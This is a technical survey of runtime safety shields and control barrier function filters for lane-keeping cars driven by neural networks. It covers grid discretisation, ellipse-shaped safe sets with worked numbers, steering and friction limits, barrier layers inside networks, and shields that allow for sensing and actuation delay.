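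In the simulation, the car approached at 2 m/s and should have stopped to let the other vehicle cross. The researchers injected a sudden acceleration that would have caused a collision, and the shield kept the car stationary. This test shows that the parts work together, but it covers only one fault at low speed.

A more basic limitation for lane keeping is that these shields are computed only from the rule and any physical constraints the user adds. They can enforce "the steering angle stays below 2°" because the shield sets the steering angle. No command sets the offset directly, so before a shield can enforce "the offset stays below 0.85 m", someone has to work out which steering angles are safe in which states, as the 25-state table does. Wu and colleagues' method could then pick a smooth angle within those limits.

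*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to rules that combine arithmetic with conditions over time. In its example, y must exceed 9 one step after x is below 10, and y must not exceed x whenever x is 10 or more. If x goes from 5 to 10, 10 is the only whole number that satisfies both rules, so the shield changes an output of 11 to 10. One version of the shield follows a single winning strategy, while the other uses the whole winning region and so allows every safe option.

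In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) include a model of the robot's motion in the rules. Before deployment, their tool checks whether a safe action exists for every possible observation. If the check fails, the engineers must change the rules or the system. At run time, the shield returns the safe action closest to the one the network proposes. The check assumes that the robot's state and action exactly determine its movements, so it doesn't account for gusts or slippery patches.

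### What a grid costs

To play the game on continuous offsets and headings, a computer can divide them into cells, as Brorholt and colleagues do. It initially marks a cell as safe only if every state in the cell obeys the rule. A command counts as leading from one cell to another if it takes even one state in the first cell to the second. A shield that wins this grid game is also correct for the original model, because the environment in the grid game can do everything it can do in the original.

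Discretisation error makes the shield cautious, because the grid model allows movements that the real car cannot make. Suppose a car drifts left at 0.3 m/s, on a grid with cells 10 cm wide and steps of 0.1 seconds. The real car moves 3 cm per step, or 30 cm in a second. But the grid model records only which cell the car is in, and a car near the left edge of its cell would cross into the next one. The model therefore allows the car to move a whole cell at every step, or a metre in a second, so the shield has to intervene much earlier than the real car requires.

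A grid that is too coarse can leave no safe states. In the 25-state lane, a rounding error of one cell in either direction would empty the safe set, just as the wind did. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every path circles an obstacle without touching it. On a grid of 16 square cells, each cell contains some state that leads to a cell already marked unsafe, so the procedure eventually marks all 16 as unsafe.

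Finer cells reduce the error, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. A lane-keeping grid might divide offsets from −0.85 to 0.85 m into steps of 1 cm and headings from −10° to 10° into steps of 0.1°. This gives 170 × 200 = 34,000 cells, which is easily manageable. Adding speed, with 80 values, raises the total to 2.7 million, and adding the current steering angle, with 100 values, raises it to 272 million. Halving the cell size in all four quantities would multiply the total by 16.

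In the car-following tests in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, the procedure classified even the starting state as unsafe when it used about 190,000 cells. Halving the cell size raised the number of cells to 1.5 million and produced a working shield in 13 to 36 minutes. Cells can be much larger in some tasks. For two cars approaching a junction, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used distances in steps of 2 m and speeds in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million states. They overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to compensate for the coarse model's errors. Steps of 2 m would be too coarse to be useful for sideways position in a 3.5 m lane.

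Limits on how abruptly the car moves also enlarge the game. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) builds such limits into the rule to guarantee smoothness, which is only a preference in Wu and colleagues' method. A limit on speed involves two successive positions, a limit on acceleration involves three, and each further limit adds one more. In the worst case, each added position multiplies the computing time by the number of positions on the grid.

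Solving the game for the simplest limits first and carrying only the surviving states forward can shorten the computation. On one grid of 540 by 120 positions, this took 24 seconds, while solving for all the limits at once did not finish within a minute. The time saved depends on how many states the early rounds remove. In another test they removed none, and the two methods took almost the same time.

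Computing which cells a command can lead to is slow. In a benchmark with a bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues needed 41 hours to compute guaranteed bounds for 3.6 million cells. Simulating the ball from 16 evenly spaced points in each cell took 19 minutes, and the resulting shield allowed no failures in a million test runs. But simulation can miss a cell that the ball could reach, so the evidence that this shield is safe is statistical and not a proof. A shield made from a coarser grid, with only four points per cell, did allow a failure in testing.

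The finished table can usually be made much smaller, because neighbouring cells tend to have the same safe commands. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a tool that computes shields automatically, merges such cells into larger rectangles. For the bouncing ball, this reduced 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions without changing any decision. A table of that size suits the small computers built into machines, but the cells are merged only after the full table has been computed, so merging does not reduce the heavy computation needed to build it.

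A better choice of coordinates reduces the computation. In the 2024 study, the researchers described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the ball no longer moves between cells along the energy axis. The change cut the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

Lane keeping has a natural candidate for the same trick. For a car that is drifting left, the offset y could be replaced with the offset at which the car would stop drifting if it steered right as hard as allowed:

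z = y + (V sin ψ)² / 2a_max

Here a_max is the largest sideways acceleration allowed. For small heading errors, z stays constant during that manoeuvre, just as the ball's energy does in flight. The edge of the safe set, which is curved when plotted against offset and heading, becomes nearly a straight line at a fixed value of z.

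## How does a shield find the smallest safe change to the steering?

When the steering command is a continuous angle, a shield can replace the table of grid cells with a formula called a control barrier function. The formula gives one number for every combination of offset and heading, and limiting how fast that number may fall limits the steering angle. If the nominal command is within the limit, the shield passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the shield steers at the limit, which is the closest safe command. The calculation is fast enough that Vörös and colleagues could run it 200 times a second on the car's own computer.

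### A number for the room that is left

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside it. For a car in a lane, h roughly measures how much room the car has left, given where it is pointing. The filter enforces one condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here α is a rate the engineer chooses, in units of one per second. While h is large, it may fall quickly, but it has to fall more slowly as the car approaches the edge of the safe set. On the edge, where h = 0, it must not fall at all.

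To see why this makes the safe set forward invariant, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt) (dh/dt + α h), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

If h starts positive, the right-hand side stays positive, so the car can keep getting closer to the edge but cannot cross it. With α = 1 per second, at least 37% of the initial h is left after one second and at least 5% after three.

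The argument only works if every state in the safe set has at least one steering command that satisfies the condition. The definition of a control barrier function includes this requirement, and not every function that is positive inside the lane meets it.

In the bicycle model, the condition turns directly into a steering limit. Writing u for tan δ, the rate of change of h is

dh/dt = A + B u

with A = (∂h/∂y) V sin ψ and B = (∂h/∂ψ) V / l. A comes from the car's sideways drift, which steering cannot change at that instant, and B u comes from the steering. The value of u that just satisfies the condition is

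u_s = −(A + α h) / B

If B is negative, steering further left uses up room, so the filter outputs the smaller of u_s and the nominal command. If B is positive, it outputs the larger of the two. If B is zero, steering has no immediate effect on h, so the filter outputs the nominal command. A filter that corrects several commands together, such as steering and braking, usually has to solve a quadratic program. This is a small optimisation problem that minimises the squared change to the commands subject to linear limits.

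### Fitting an ellipse into the lane

Vörös and colleagues build their h from the four corner conditions. The condition for the front left corner appeared in the first section. For the rear left corner, with l_r the length of car behind the rear axle, it is

y − l_r sin ψ + (w/2) cos ψ < y_max

The two conditions on the right mirror the two on the left. Together, the four conditions define a sharp-cornered region of headings and offsets, but a control barrier function needs a region with a smooth edge.

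The first step is to straighten the region's sides by setting sin ψ ≈ ψ and cos ψ ≈ 1. Let m = y_max − w/2 be the room on each side of a car parallel to the lane, p = l + l_f the distance from the rear axle to the front bumper, and q = l_r the distance from the rear axle to the rear bumper. The four conditions become

|y + pψ| ≤ m

|y − qψ| ≤ m

These conditions describe a parallelogram. The middle of the front bumper, at offset y + pψ, and the middle of the rear bumper, at offset y − qψ, must both stay within m of the lane centre. For the test car, the straightened conditions are slightly stricter than the exact ones at all the headings that matter, so the approximation errs on the safe side.

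The second step is to find the largest ellipse that fits inside the parallelogram. If the two bumper offsets serve as coordinates, the parallelogram becomes a square with sides of length 2m, and the largest ellipse inside a square is a circle of radius m. This change of coordinates multiplies all areas by the same factor, so the largest ellipse in one picture is also the largest in the other. The safe set is therefore

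(y + pψ)² + (y − qψ)² ≤ m²

Multiplying out and dividing by p² + q² gives the barrier function:

h = −ψ² + bψy + cy² + d

b = −2(p − q) / (p² + q²)

c = −2 / (p² + q²)

d = m² / (p² + q²)

In their 2026 paper on steering lag, Chen and colleagues print b with p + q instead of p − q. The derivation shows that the minus sign is right, and a formula in their own appendix follows only from the minus sign. If the test car's software used the printed coefficients, it would classify the car as safe when it was 1.05 m left of centre and pointing 20° to the right, even though its rear left corner would be about 35 cm over the line. An earlier version of the filter, in *Safety Filter for Lane-Keeping Control* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), can't be used to check the sign because it leaves out the rear overhang, so q = 0 and both signs give the same ellipse.

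The test car has a wheelbase of 2.8 m, overhangs of 0.6 m at each end and a width of 1.8 m, and half the lane is 1.75 m wide. So m = 0.85 m, p = 3.4 m and q = 0.6 m, and the coefficients are b = −0.470, c = −0.168 and d = 0.0606.

The ellipse gives a formula simple enough to solve by hand, but it covers only π/4 of the parallelogram, or about 79%. At zero heading, it allows an offset of up to 0.60 m, although the car would still be in its lane at 0.85 m. The filter would therefore steer a car driving parallel to the lane at 0.7 m from the centre back towards the middle, even though the car is in no danger.

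Because b is negative, the ellipse is tilted. Its leftmost point is at an offset of 0.73 m, with the car pointing about 10° to the right. The tilt makes h a valid control barrier function. In the states where B is zero, including this one, steering has no immediate effect on h, but h rises anyway because the car is already moving back towards the centre. If the ellipse tilted the other way, the car would be drifting outwards in those states.

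### One correction in numbers

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s, is 0.4 m left of centre and points 0.05 radians (2.9°) to the left. Its front left corner is 28 cm from the line. With α = 1 per second,

h = 0.0606 − 0.0025 − 0.0094 − 0.0268 = 0.0219

A = −0.0631 and B = −0.823

u_s = −(−0.0631 + 0.0219) / (−0.823) = −0.0501

This corresponds to a steering angle of 2.87° to the right, the minimum the filter requires. Even with the wheels straight, the drift makes h fall by 0.0631 per second, almost three times the 0.0219 that the condition allows.

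If the network outputs 3° to the left, h would fall by 0.106 per second and reach zero in about a fifth of a second. The smallest change that satisfies the condition is nearly 6°, so the filter replaces the command with 2.87° to the right. If the network outputs 4° to the right, the command already satisfies the condition and the filter leaves it unchanged.

Changing α can change whether the filter allows a steering command. With α = 5 per second, the limit in the same state is 3.2° to the left, so the network's command of 3° to the left would pass. A high α makes the filter more permissive in the middle of the lane, but the car then reaches the edge of the safe set faster and the filter has to correct it more sharply. The safe set is mathematically forward invariant for any positive α, but on a real car a low α leaves more time for delays and model errors to show up before the car reaches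 the edge.

The condition also assumes that the filter updates its command continuously, whereas a computer holds each command for one time step. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, point out that a filter derived this way needs short steps, and cite a simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions. They use a version of the condition for separate time steps instead:

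h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) h(current state), with λ between 0 and 1

This version is exact for a model that moves in steps, but h at the next state is usually not a straight-line function of the command, so finding the closest safe command can be too slow while driving. Squires and colleagues therefore tested approximate substitutes for this search on simulated aircraft and on cars merging between lanes. None led to a safety violation, and performance stayed close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning even when the substitute ignored the learned command.

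The time step makes little difference to the ellipse filter at low speed. If the car in the example holds 2.87° to the right for 0.05 seconds, as it would with 20 commands per second, h ends up at 0.0210. The version for separate steps, with λ = 0.05, requires h to be at least 0.0208.

### On the test track

Vörös and colleagues first tried the filter in simulation, with a steering angle that swung between 5° left and 5° right whatever the car did. At 8 m/s, the car repeatedly crossed the lines without the filter but stayed in its lane with it. The run started at the lane centre with the car pointing 14.3° to the right, just beyond the 14.1° that the ellipse allows there. The first correction therefore produced the most sideways acceleration, about 4 m/s², and later ones produced about 2 m/s² or less.

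The track tests used a purpose-built car with electronically controlled steering. An automatic speed controller brought the car up to 6, 8 or 10 m/s and held it there. The computer then set a virtual lane 3.5 m wide around the car's current position and direction. The driver controlled only the steering and could not see the lane. He knew only that he had started near its centre, and he found its edges by trying to steer out and feeling the filter respond. The filter used α = 1 per second and received a new position and heading from the satellite and inertial system at every step.

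The car stayed in the virtual lane at all three speeds, though it strayed slightly outside the ellipse. The sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s², although the filter sometimes changed the steering angle abruptly. Vörös and colleagues observed that the car turned with a delay after the steering angle changed, which they attributed to tyre behaviour and flexibility in the steering system.

These tests did not use a neural network or a camera. The filter's equations apply unchanged to a neural controller, because the formula for u_s uses only the car's state and the model, and the filter uses the nominal command only in the final comparison. The tests also show that a real car follows the corrections closely enough at these speeds.

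Camera-based filters need an extra margin because their position data is less accurate than the data in these tests. An offset error of 10 cm takes up a sixth of the 0.60 m that the ellipse allows at zero heading. The tests also do not show how a filter performs when a network's output jumps between successive images, because a human driver steered the car and humans turn the wheel smoothly.

Two related projects tested this kind of filter on cars. *Safe Lane-Keeping With Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 journal article by Vörös, Jiang and colleagues, analyses the filter on top of an automatic lane-keeping controller, including its effect on passenger comfort, and confirms in vehicle experiments that it keeps the car in its lane. *Safeguard Protected Preview Lane Keeping Control for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a barrier-based safeguard running beside a controller that used a commercial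 Mobileye camera module to find the lane. The researchers tested it on a hybrid Lincoln saloon on open roads and at Mcity, a test facility for automated vehicles. The safeguard was designed to stay inactive while the car was safe. It supervised a conventional controller that steered based on the road ahead, not an end-to-end network.

### How sharply the car has to steer

The closed formula for u_s assumes that the car can steer at any angle. On the edge of the ellipse, h is zero, so the limit reduces to −A/B, in which the speed cancels out. For the test car, the largest steering angle required on the edge is about 10°, at any speed.

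Passenger cars can turn their wheels by 10°, but doing so at high speed makes them lose grip. In the bicycle model, the sideways acceleration is V² tan δ / l, so 10° of steering gives about 4 m/s² at 8 m/s and about 57 m/s² at 30 m/s, nearly six times gravity. With the limit of 4.9 m/s² from the first section, the car can hold every point on the edge of the ellipse only up to about 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h.

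The track tests at 10 m/s were consistent with this limit because they did not reach the demanding parts of the edge. At that speed, a sideways acceleration below 2 m/s² means a steering angle of at most about 3°.

The problem arises because the ellipse has the same shape at every speed. It includes a car that is 0.45 m left of centre and points 4° to the left. At 30 m/s, that car drifts another 0.45 m before a sideways deceleration of 4.9 m/s² stops the drift, which puts it about 5 cm over the line. A filter for motorway speeds needs a smaller safe set that excludes such states.

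Adding a steering limit to the filter's optimisation without changing h is not enough. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (Hunter and Enyioha, 2026) takes this approach with a neural network that steers a small simulated racing car using laser distance measurements. There, h is the distance to the nearest wall minus a safety margin of up to 10 cm, and the filter finds the steering angle closest to the network's output that is within ±40° and satisfies the barrier condition.

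If the nearest wall is straight ahead, however, B is zero and the condition becomes v ≤ α h, where v is the car's speed. When the car is too close to the wall to meet this condition, no steering angle can fix that. Hunter and Enyioha acknowledge that their filter does not make a safe set forward invariant in the usual sense, and they describe its guarantee as local and instantaneous.

Production cars may also limit steering torque. According to *OpenLKA*, some lane-keeping systems command a steering angle directly, while others command a torque from the power-steering motor, and manufacturers such as Volkswagen cap that torque for safety. A capped motor may be too weak for the large corrections that a sharp curve requires. If the wheels do not reach the filter's angle, the proof does not apply.

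A sounder approach is to build the steering limit into the safe set. The backward computation in the previous section produces such a set, called a control invariant set. From every state in it, some permitted command keeps the system inside the set.

*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes such sets for vehicles modelled by neural networks. The paper's network predicts how the car moves but does not steer it. It has only two hidden layers, of eight and four neurons, and was trained on a million examples generated with the bicycle model.

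The lane-keeping example has a car 5 m long and 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane, travelling at 6 m/s with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The state consists of the offsets of the car's rear and front from the lane centre, much like the coordinates that turn the parallelogram into a square. Both offsets must stay within 0.75 m. The procedure divides this square into 1,024 small cells and removes any cell for which it cannot find one steering angle that takes every state in the cell into the remaining set. An optimisation program searches the full continuous range of angles, so only the states need a grid.

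With steering limited to 5°, the procedure removed part of the square and stopped after 27 rounds. It called the optimisation program 5,478 times at about 0.08 seconds per call, or roughly seven minutes in total. With a limit of 20°, it kept the whole square and stopped after one round. The results differ because of the hardest corner of the square, where the rear of the car is at its right-hand limit and the front is at its left-hand limit, so the car points 17° to the left. In the bicycle model, keeping the front from going any further left takes about 16.5° of right steering, which is possible with a limit of 20° but not with 5°.

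A finer grid of 4,096 cells gave a larger safe set, for the same reason as in the previous section. The result depends on the steering limit, as it should, whereas the ellipse would be the same for both limits. But the ellipse needs no search, and its formula shows how each dimension of the car affects the set.

Li and colleagues use the set in a controller that plans five steps ahead and took about 7 milliseconds per decision in simulation. A shield could use the same set to choose the safe steering angle nearest to a driving network's command. The guarantee would cover only the motion that the small network predicts. Those predictions differed from the bicycle model's by at most about 1 cm per step, and Li and colleagues leave the effect of that error to future work.

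### Curved roads

The ellipse filter is for a straight lane. On a bend, the lane's direction changes as the car moves along it, so the heading error changes even if the wheels are straight:

dψ/dt = (V / l) tan δ − κ V cos ψ / (1 − κ y)

Here κ is the curvature, one divided by the radius of the bend, and is positive for bends to the left. The extra term shifts the steering limit. In the worked example, the filter required at least 2.87° of right steering on a straight road. On a left-hand bend of radius 50 m, the same calculation allows up to about 0.4° of left steering, and on a right-hand bend of the same radius, it requires at least 6.0° of right steering. A filter without this term would wrongly steer the car towards the outside of the left-hand bend and would correct too little on the right-hand bend.

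The corner conditions also change, because the lane curves along the length of the car. The front bumper is 3.4 m ahead of the rear axle, so on the left-hand bend it is about 12 cm further to the outside than the straight-lane formula gives. A filter for bends has to add this offset to its margins or describe the lane's edges more exactly.

Chen and colleagues leave curved roads to future work. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) represents each road boundary more exactly, as a chain of short straight segments that can follow any shape. Its filter solves a quadratic program at each step and is meant for motion planners, including learned ones. In numerical experiments on various complicated road layouts, the filter ran up to 40 times a second, fast enough for a controller that outputs 20 commands per second.

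### Tyres that slip

At higher speeds, a car's motion depends on how far its tyres slip sideways, which the bicycle model leaves out. Barrier functions can handle slip with a different model and safe set.

*Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) also uses an ellipse, but its axes are the sideslip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it is moving) and the rate at which the car is turning. Inside the ellipse, a driver or controller can still recover from a slide. The filter changes the driver's commands when they would take the car outside it. This protects against spinning, but the ellipse does not account for the car's position in the lane, so a second condition would have to keep the car between the lines.

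Hamilton–Jacobi reachability handles position, slip and steering limits together. It assigns each state a value, which is the closest the car will come to the road edge if it steers as well as possible against the worst disturbances. If the value is positive, the car can stay on the road. The method solves the continuous form of the game in the previous section, and its exact solution gives the largest possible safe set for a given model. The computation needed for an exact solution on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

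*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a grid by training a neural network to approximate the value. Its vehicle model has eight quantities, including sideslip, turning rate and the current steering angle, and limits the steering angle to about 30° and its rate of change to about 34° per second. The network also receives the shape of the road boundaries over the next 254 m and the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road.

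At each step, the filter tries 129 candidate commands, including the nominal one. For each, it predicts the next state and checks whether the value falls too fast, much as a barrier condition would. It then outputs the acceptable candidate closest to the nominal command. If no candidate is acceptable, the filter switches to a recovery policy that the researchers trained together with the value network.

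In simulation, the researchers paired the filter with a controller tuned to drive too fast for the car's tyres. The car left the track in every trial without the filter, but stayed within the boundaries in every trial when the filter had the correct friction coefficient, including on 11 tracks not used to train the network.

The results were much worse when the filter assumed the wrong friction. When the true friction coefficient was 0.92, an error of 0.1 did no harm. An error of 0.2 made the car leave the track in 40% of trials when the assumed value was too low and in 43% when it was too high. An error of 0.3 did so in about 90% of trials either way. Overestimating grip was especially dangerous on a slippery surface. When the true coefficient was 0.72, an estimate 0.2 too high caused failure in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for an estimate 0.2 too low.

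Assuming the lowest friction is not automatically safe, though the failures from underestimating grip are less obvious than those from overestimating it. A filter that assumes a slippery road intervenes more often, and its corrections are wrong for a car that grips better than expected.

A professional driver tried to drive a real car out of a corridor on a dry test surface, reaching 20.8 m/s and accelerations of up to about 0.99 g. The car stayed within the corridor in every session. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time and often reversed the steering direction near the edge. This shows that a filter can work close to the limit of grip and at twice the speed of the tests by Vörös and colleagues.

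But the corridor was 6.8 m wide, almost twice the width of the lane in those tests. The safety condition applied only to the car's centre of gravity, not to its corners. The car's position again came from a satellite system, and the filter needed a powerful graphics processor.

The ellipse filter has a short safety proof, but only for a crude model of the car. The filter of Sahin and colleagues uses a far more realistic model, but its trained network only approximates the true value, so they do not claim that the resulting set is certified safe. Using that network as a shield would add a second unverified network to the system.

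### Barrier layers inside the network

Some researchers build the barrier condition into the driving network itself. The network's last layer takes the steering command from the earlier layers and changes it to the nearest command that satisfies the condition. An external filter does the same calculation, but this layer is already present during training, so the training algorithm can account for the corrections when it adjusts the other layers.

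BarrierNet, a design from 2023, solves a quadratic program in this layer and imposes all its safety conditions at once. This fails if the conditions conflict. For example, if an obstacle blocks the lane, there may be no command that both avoids it and keeps the car between the lines.

*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) therefore ranks the conditions and applies them one after another. Each step uses a closed formula like the one for u_s, and the most important condition comes last so that it can override the others. Conditions without a clear ranking can be applied in more than one order. The network computes a command for several permitted orders, then either selects one or takes a weighted average. It also learns the rate in each barrier condition from examples, so an engineer doesn't have to choose it.

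They tested the design in VISTA, a driving simulator, with networks that steer from camera images. Avoiding collisions ranked above keeping to the lane.

| Network | Runs without a collision | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no barrier layer | 15% | 2% |
| BarrierNet with lane limits | 0% | 0% |
| BarrierNet without lane limits | 100% | 29% |
| PoSafeNet, averaging | 100% | 20% |
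| PoSafeNet, selecting | 100% | 37% |

With lane limits, BarrierNet never left its lane but always crashed. PoSafeNet always avoided the obstacles but spent between a fifth and more than a third of the time outside the lane. These results support ranking the safety conditions as a way to avoid collisions, but they don't show that a barrier layer keeps a car in its lane, because PoSafeNet gives up lane keeping whenever it conflicts with avoiding an obstacle. Wong and colleagues also note that the driving task may not meet the geometric conditions of their theorem, so the evidence for PoSafeNet's safety on that task is only empirical.

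Car-following tests by Brorholt and colleagues showed that training with the corrections in place has an advantage. An external filter can provide the same advantage if the engineers switch it on during training. Unlike a barrier layer, it can also protect a network that a supplier has already trained.

The two approaches differ most in what engineers have to check after retraining the network. With a barrier layer, retraining can change the rates in the safety conditions and, if the network also estimates the car's position, the state those conditions depend on. The ellipse filter's coefficients depend only on the car's dimensions and the lane width, so retraining does not change them.

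## What if the steering command takes effect late?

The filters in the previous section correct the steering as if the car's position were current and the wheels turned instantly. In a real car, the position is slightly old when it reaches the filter, and the wheels take time to turn. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2023) put the typical delay in automated vehicles at a few tenths of a second. At 20 m/s, a car travels 6 m during a 0.3-second delay. That delay is nearly half the time a 1° steering error takes to carry the car over the line. A shield that ignores the delay can let the car leave its lane even if the shield's proof is correct.

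### Sensing, inference and actuation

Sensing delay is the time from a measurement, such as a camera exposure, until the shield receives the resulting position. Inference delay is the time the network takes to turn an image into a command. Actuation delay is the time from the shield's output until the wheels reach the commanded angle.

With sensing delay, the shield checks commands against an old position, and with actuation delay, its corrections take effect late. The effect of inference delay depends on the design. If an end-to-end network steers and a satellite receiver supplies the position, the network's command is stale, but the shield can still check it against a fresh position. In a modular car, the shield may get the car's position from the same perception network as the control law, in which case the network's computing time adds to the sensing delay.

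Inference delay alone can make a good network fail. In *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) trained a small end-to-end network to steer a 1:10-scale car around a 17 m track at about 2 m/s. The network needed 24 milliseconds per image on the car's computer. They then added a delay before each command. The network could still drive at the training speed with a total delay of 49 milliseconds, but not with 74. In 74 milliseconds, the car moves about 15 cm, on a track 70–80 cm wide. The added delay also made the commands less frequent, so the test does not isolate the effect of lateness.

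Tampuu and colleagues point out that the effect of a delay on steering depends on how far the car travels before a command takes effect, which is the delay multiplied by the car's speed. They compensated by training the network to match each image with the command that the human driver gave slightly later.

Khalil and Kwon tested a similar idea in a simulator in *ANEC*. Their basic lane-keeping network left its lane once at a top speed of 65 km/h and 11 times at 90 km/h. A second network, trained to output future commands, left the lane 7 times at 90 km/h, and a speed-dependent mixture of the two left it 6 times. Khalil and Kwon attribute the failures at high speed to latency, but the training drives never exceeded 65 km/h, so the unfamiliar speed may account for some of them. In tests by Tampuu and colleagues with no added delay, a network trained at low speed hit no walls in ten slow laps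 but hit walls 10 times in ten fast laps.

Training a network to anticipate the delay makes unsafe commands less frequent, but the shield still has to account for its own outdated position data and for slow steering.

### Checking a command for as long as it lasts

While a network computes its next command, the wheels usually hold the previous one. Suppose the test car from the previous section travels at 10 m/s, is 0.5 m left of centre and points 1° to the left, and the network commands 2° to the left. The front left corner is still inside the line after a tenth of a second, but crosses it after about 0.35 seconds if the command stays in force. A shield that checks the lane-keeping rule only when a command arrives would miss the crossing.

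Hao Xu's Virginia Tech thesis, *Safety of Self-driving Cars*, addresses this problem for an end-to-end lane-keeping network. Earlier methods for generating shields from rules did not account for the time needed to compute an output, during which the car could break a rule. Xu writes the safety properties in a formal language and synthesises a delay-aware shield from them. The shield uses a prediction to check each of the network's commands against the properties over the whole delay, and corrects the command if it finds a violation.

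Xu tested the shield in a simulator and with a 1/16-scale truck on a real, curving lane, and reports that it made the system safer. The trials are relevant here because they combined an end-to-end network, a lane-keeping rule and a shield that allows for delay. But a model truck does not reproduce the tyres or steering mechanism of a full-size car, so the trials provide little evidence about actuation delay at road speeds.

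### Playing the game with old information

The safety game described earlier assumes that the shield receives the current state before every move. Cano Córdoba and colleagues extend it to a worst-case delay of δ steps. The shield then has the state from δ steps ago and a queue of the δ commands sent since. It computes the set of all states the car could now be in, called the forward set, and passes a command only if it is safe in all of them.

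The 25-state lane shows why this is necessary. Take the version in which a crosswind can push the car one cell to the left at any step. Suppose the car starts at the lane centre, pointing straight ahead, and the ordinary shield receives each state one step late:

1. The network holds its heading, which is safe at the centre. The wind pushes the car to offset 1.
2. The shield still has the car at the centre, so it lets the network hold its heading again. The wind pushes the car to offset 2.
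3. The shield now has the car at offset 1 and steers right. This comes one step too late to stop a third push from taking the car out of its lane.

A shield that allows for the delay would act at step 2. The car's last known position is the centre and the queued command is "hold", so the car is now at offset 0 or 1. Steering right and holding are both safe at offset 0, but only steering right is safe at offset 1, so the shield has to steer right even if the wind has not blown and the car is still at the centre.

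The table shows the results of solving this game for longer delays. A "situation" consists of the car's heading, which the wind does not affect, and the set of offsets at which the car could now be.

| Delay | Situations from which the car can stay in its lane | Of these, situations with more than one safe command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| One step | 8 | 2 |
| Two steps | 4 | 0 |
| Three steps | 0 | 0 |

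With a delay of two steps, a shield still exists, but only one command is safe in each situation, so the network has no influence on the steering. With three steps, no shield can guarantee that the car obeys the rule. These limits come from delay and wind together. Without wind, the shield could calculate the car's present state exactly from the old state and the queued commands.

The same method works when the steering command takes effect a fixed number of steps late, because in both cases the shield has to choose a command for a state it cannot yet observe.

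### Keeping the computation manageable

The obvious way to solve the delayed game is to treat the queue as part of the state and use the ordinary algorithm. Each step of delay then multiplies the number of states by the number of commands. With three commands and a delay of two steps, the 25 states become 225. The lane grid from the section on safety games has 34,000 cells. With 20 steering angles and 20 commands per second, it would grow to 13.6 million states for a delay of 0.1 seconds and to over two trillion for 0.3 seconds.

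Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an incremental algorithm from earlier work on delayed games. It relies on the fact that a state from which the controller cannot win with a short delay is also lost with a longer one:

1. Solve the game without delay and delete the losing states.
2. Solve the game for a delay of one step, using only the states that are left, and delete the new losing states.
3. Repeat, adding one step at a time, until the required delay is reached.

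In the windy lane, the computation for zero delay removes 13 of the 25 states, which leaves 36 combinations of state and command for the next round instead of 75. The worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the delay, but the algorithm is much faster in practice.

They computed shields for two braking tasks in the driving simulator CARLA, with half-second steps. The computing times were:

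| Delay | Another car at a junction | Pedestrian at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

Each extra step of delay multiplied the computation time by about 3.5 to 4. The car in these tests could only accelerate, brake or coast, so each step tripled the number of possible queues. Computation time could grow much faster for a shield that chose among 20 steering angles, depending on how many states the early rounds remove.

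### Choosing a replacement without knowing the state

When several commands are safe, a delay-resilient shield needs a way to choose between them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two measures of how good a state is: robustness, which is the distance in steps to an unsafe state, as in the ordinary game, and controllability, which is the longest delay with which the controller could still win from that state. Because the exact state is unknown, the shield picks the command with the best average value over the forward set. Averaging cannot weaken the guarantee, because the shield chooses only among commands that are safe in every possible state.

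The experiment compared the two measures in a grid world, where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Delay | Interventions, robustness | Interventions, controllability | Treasures, robustness | Treasures, controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 85.0 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 1 step | 107.5 | 95.9 | 34.3 | 33.9 |
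| 2 steps | 114.1 | 106.9 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| 3 steps | 122.0 | 122.7 | 26.8 | 27.5 |

Controllability reduced interventions by 11% at a delay of one step but gave no benefit at three. Controllability and robustness usually picked the same action, and robustness takes less computation. The delay mattered far more than the choice of measure. A three-step delay reduced the robot's treasure count by more than a third.

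In the CARLA tests, the shields prevented a collision in every junction scenario. With a longer delay, they braked earlier and switched on and off several times during one approach to the junction, because they guarded against worst-case behaviour that often did not happen. Such switching may be tolerable in braking, but it would make the car weave if the shield controlled steering.

These tests concern braking for other road users, not steering. Their half-second steps are also far too long for lane keeping, because a car travelling at 20 m/s with a 1° steering error drifts most of the way to the lane line in one step.

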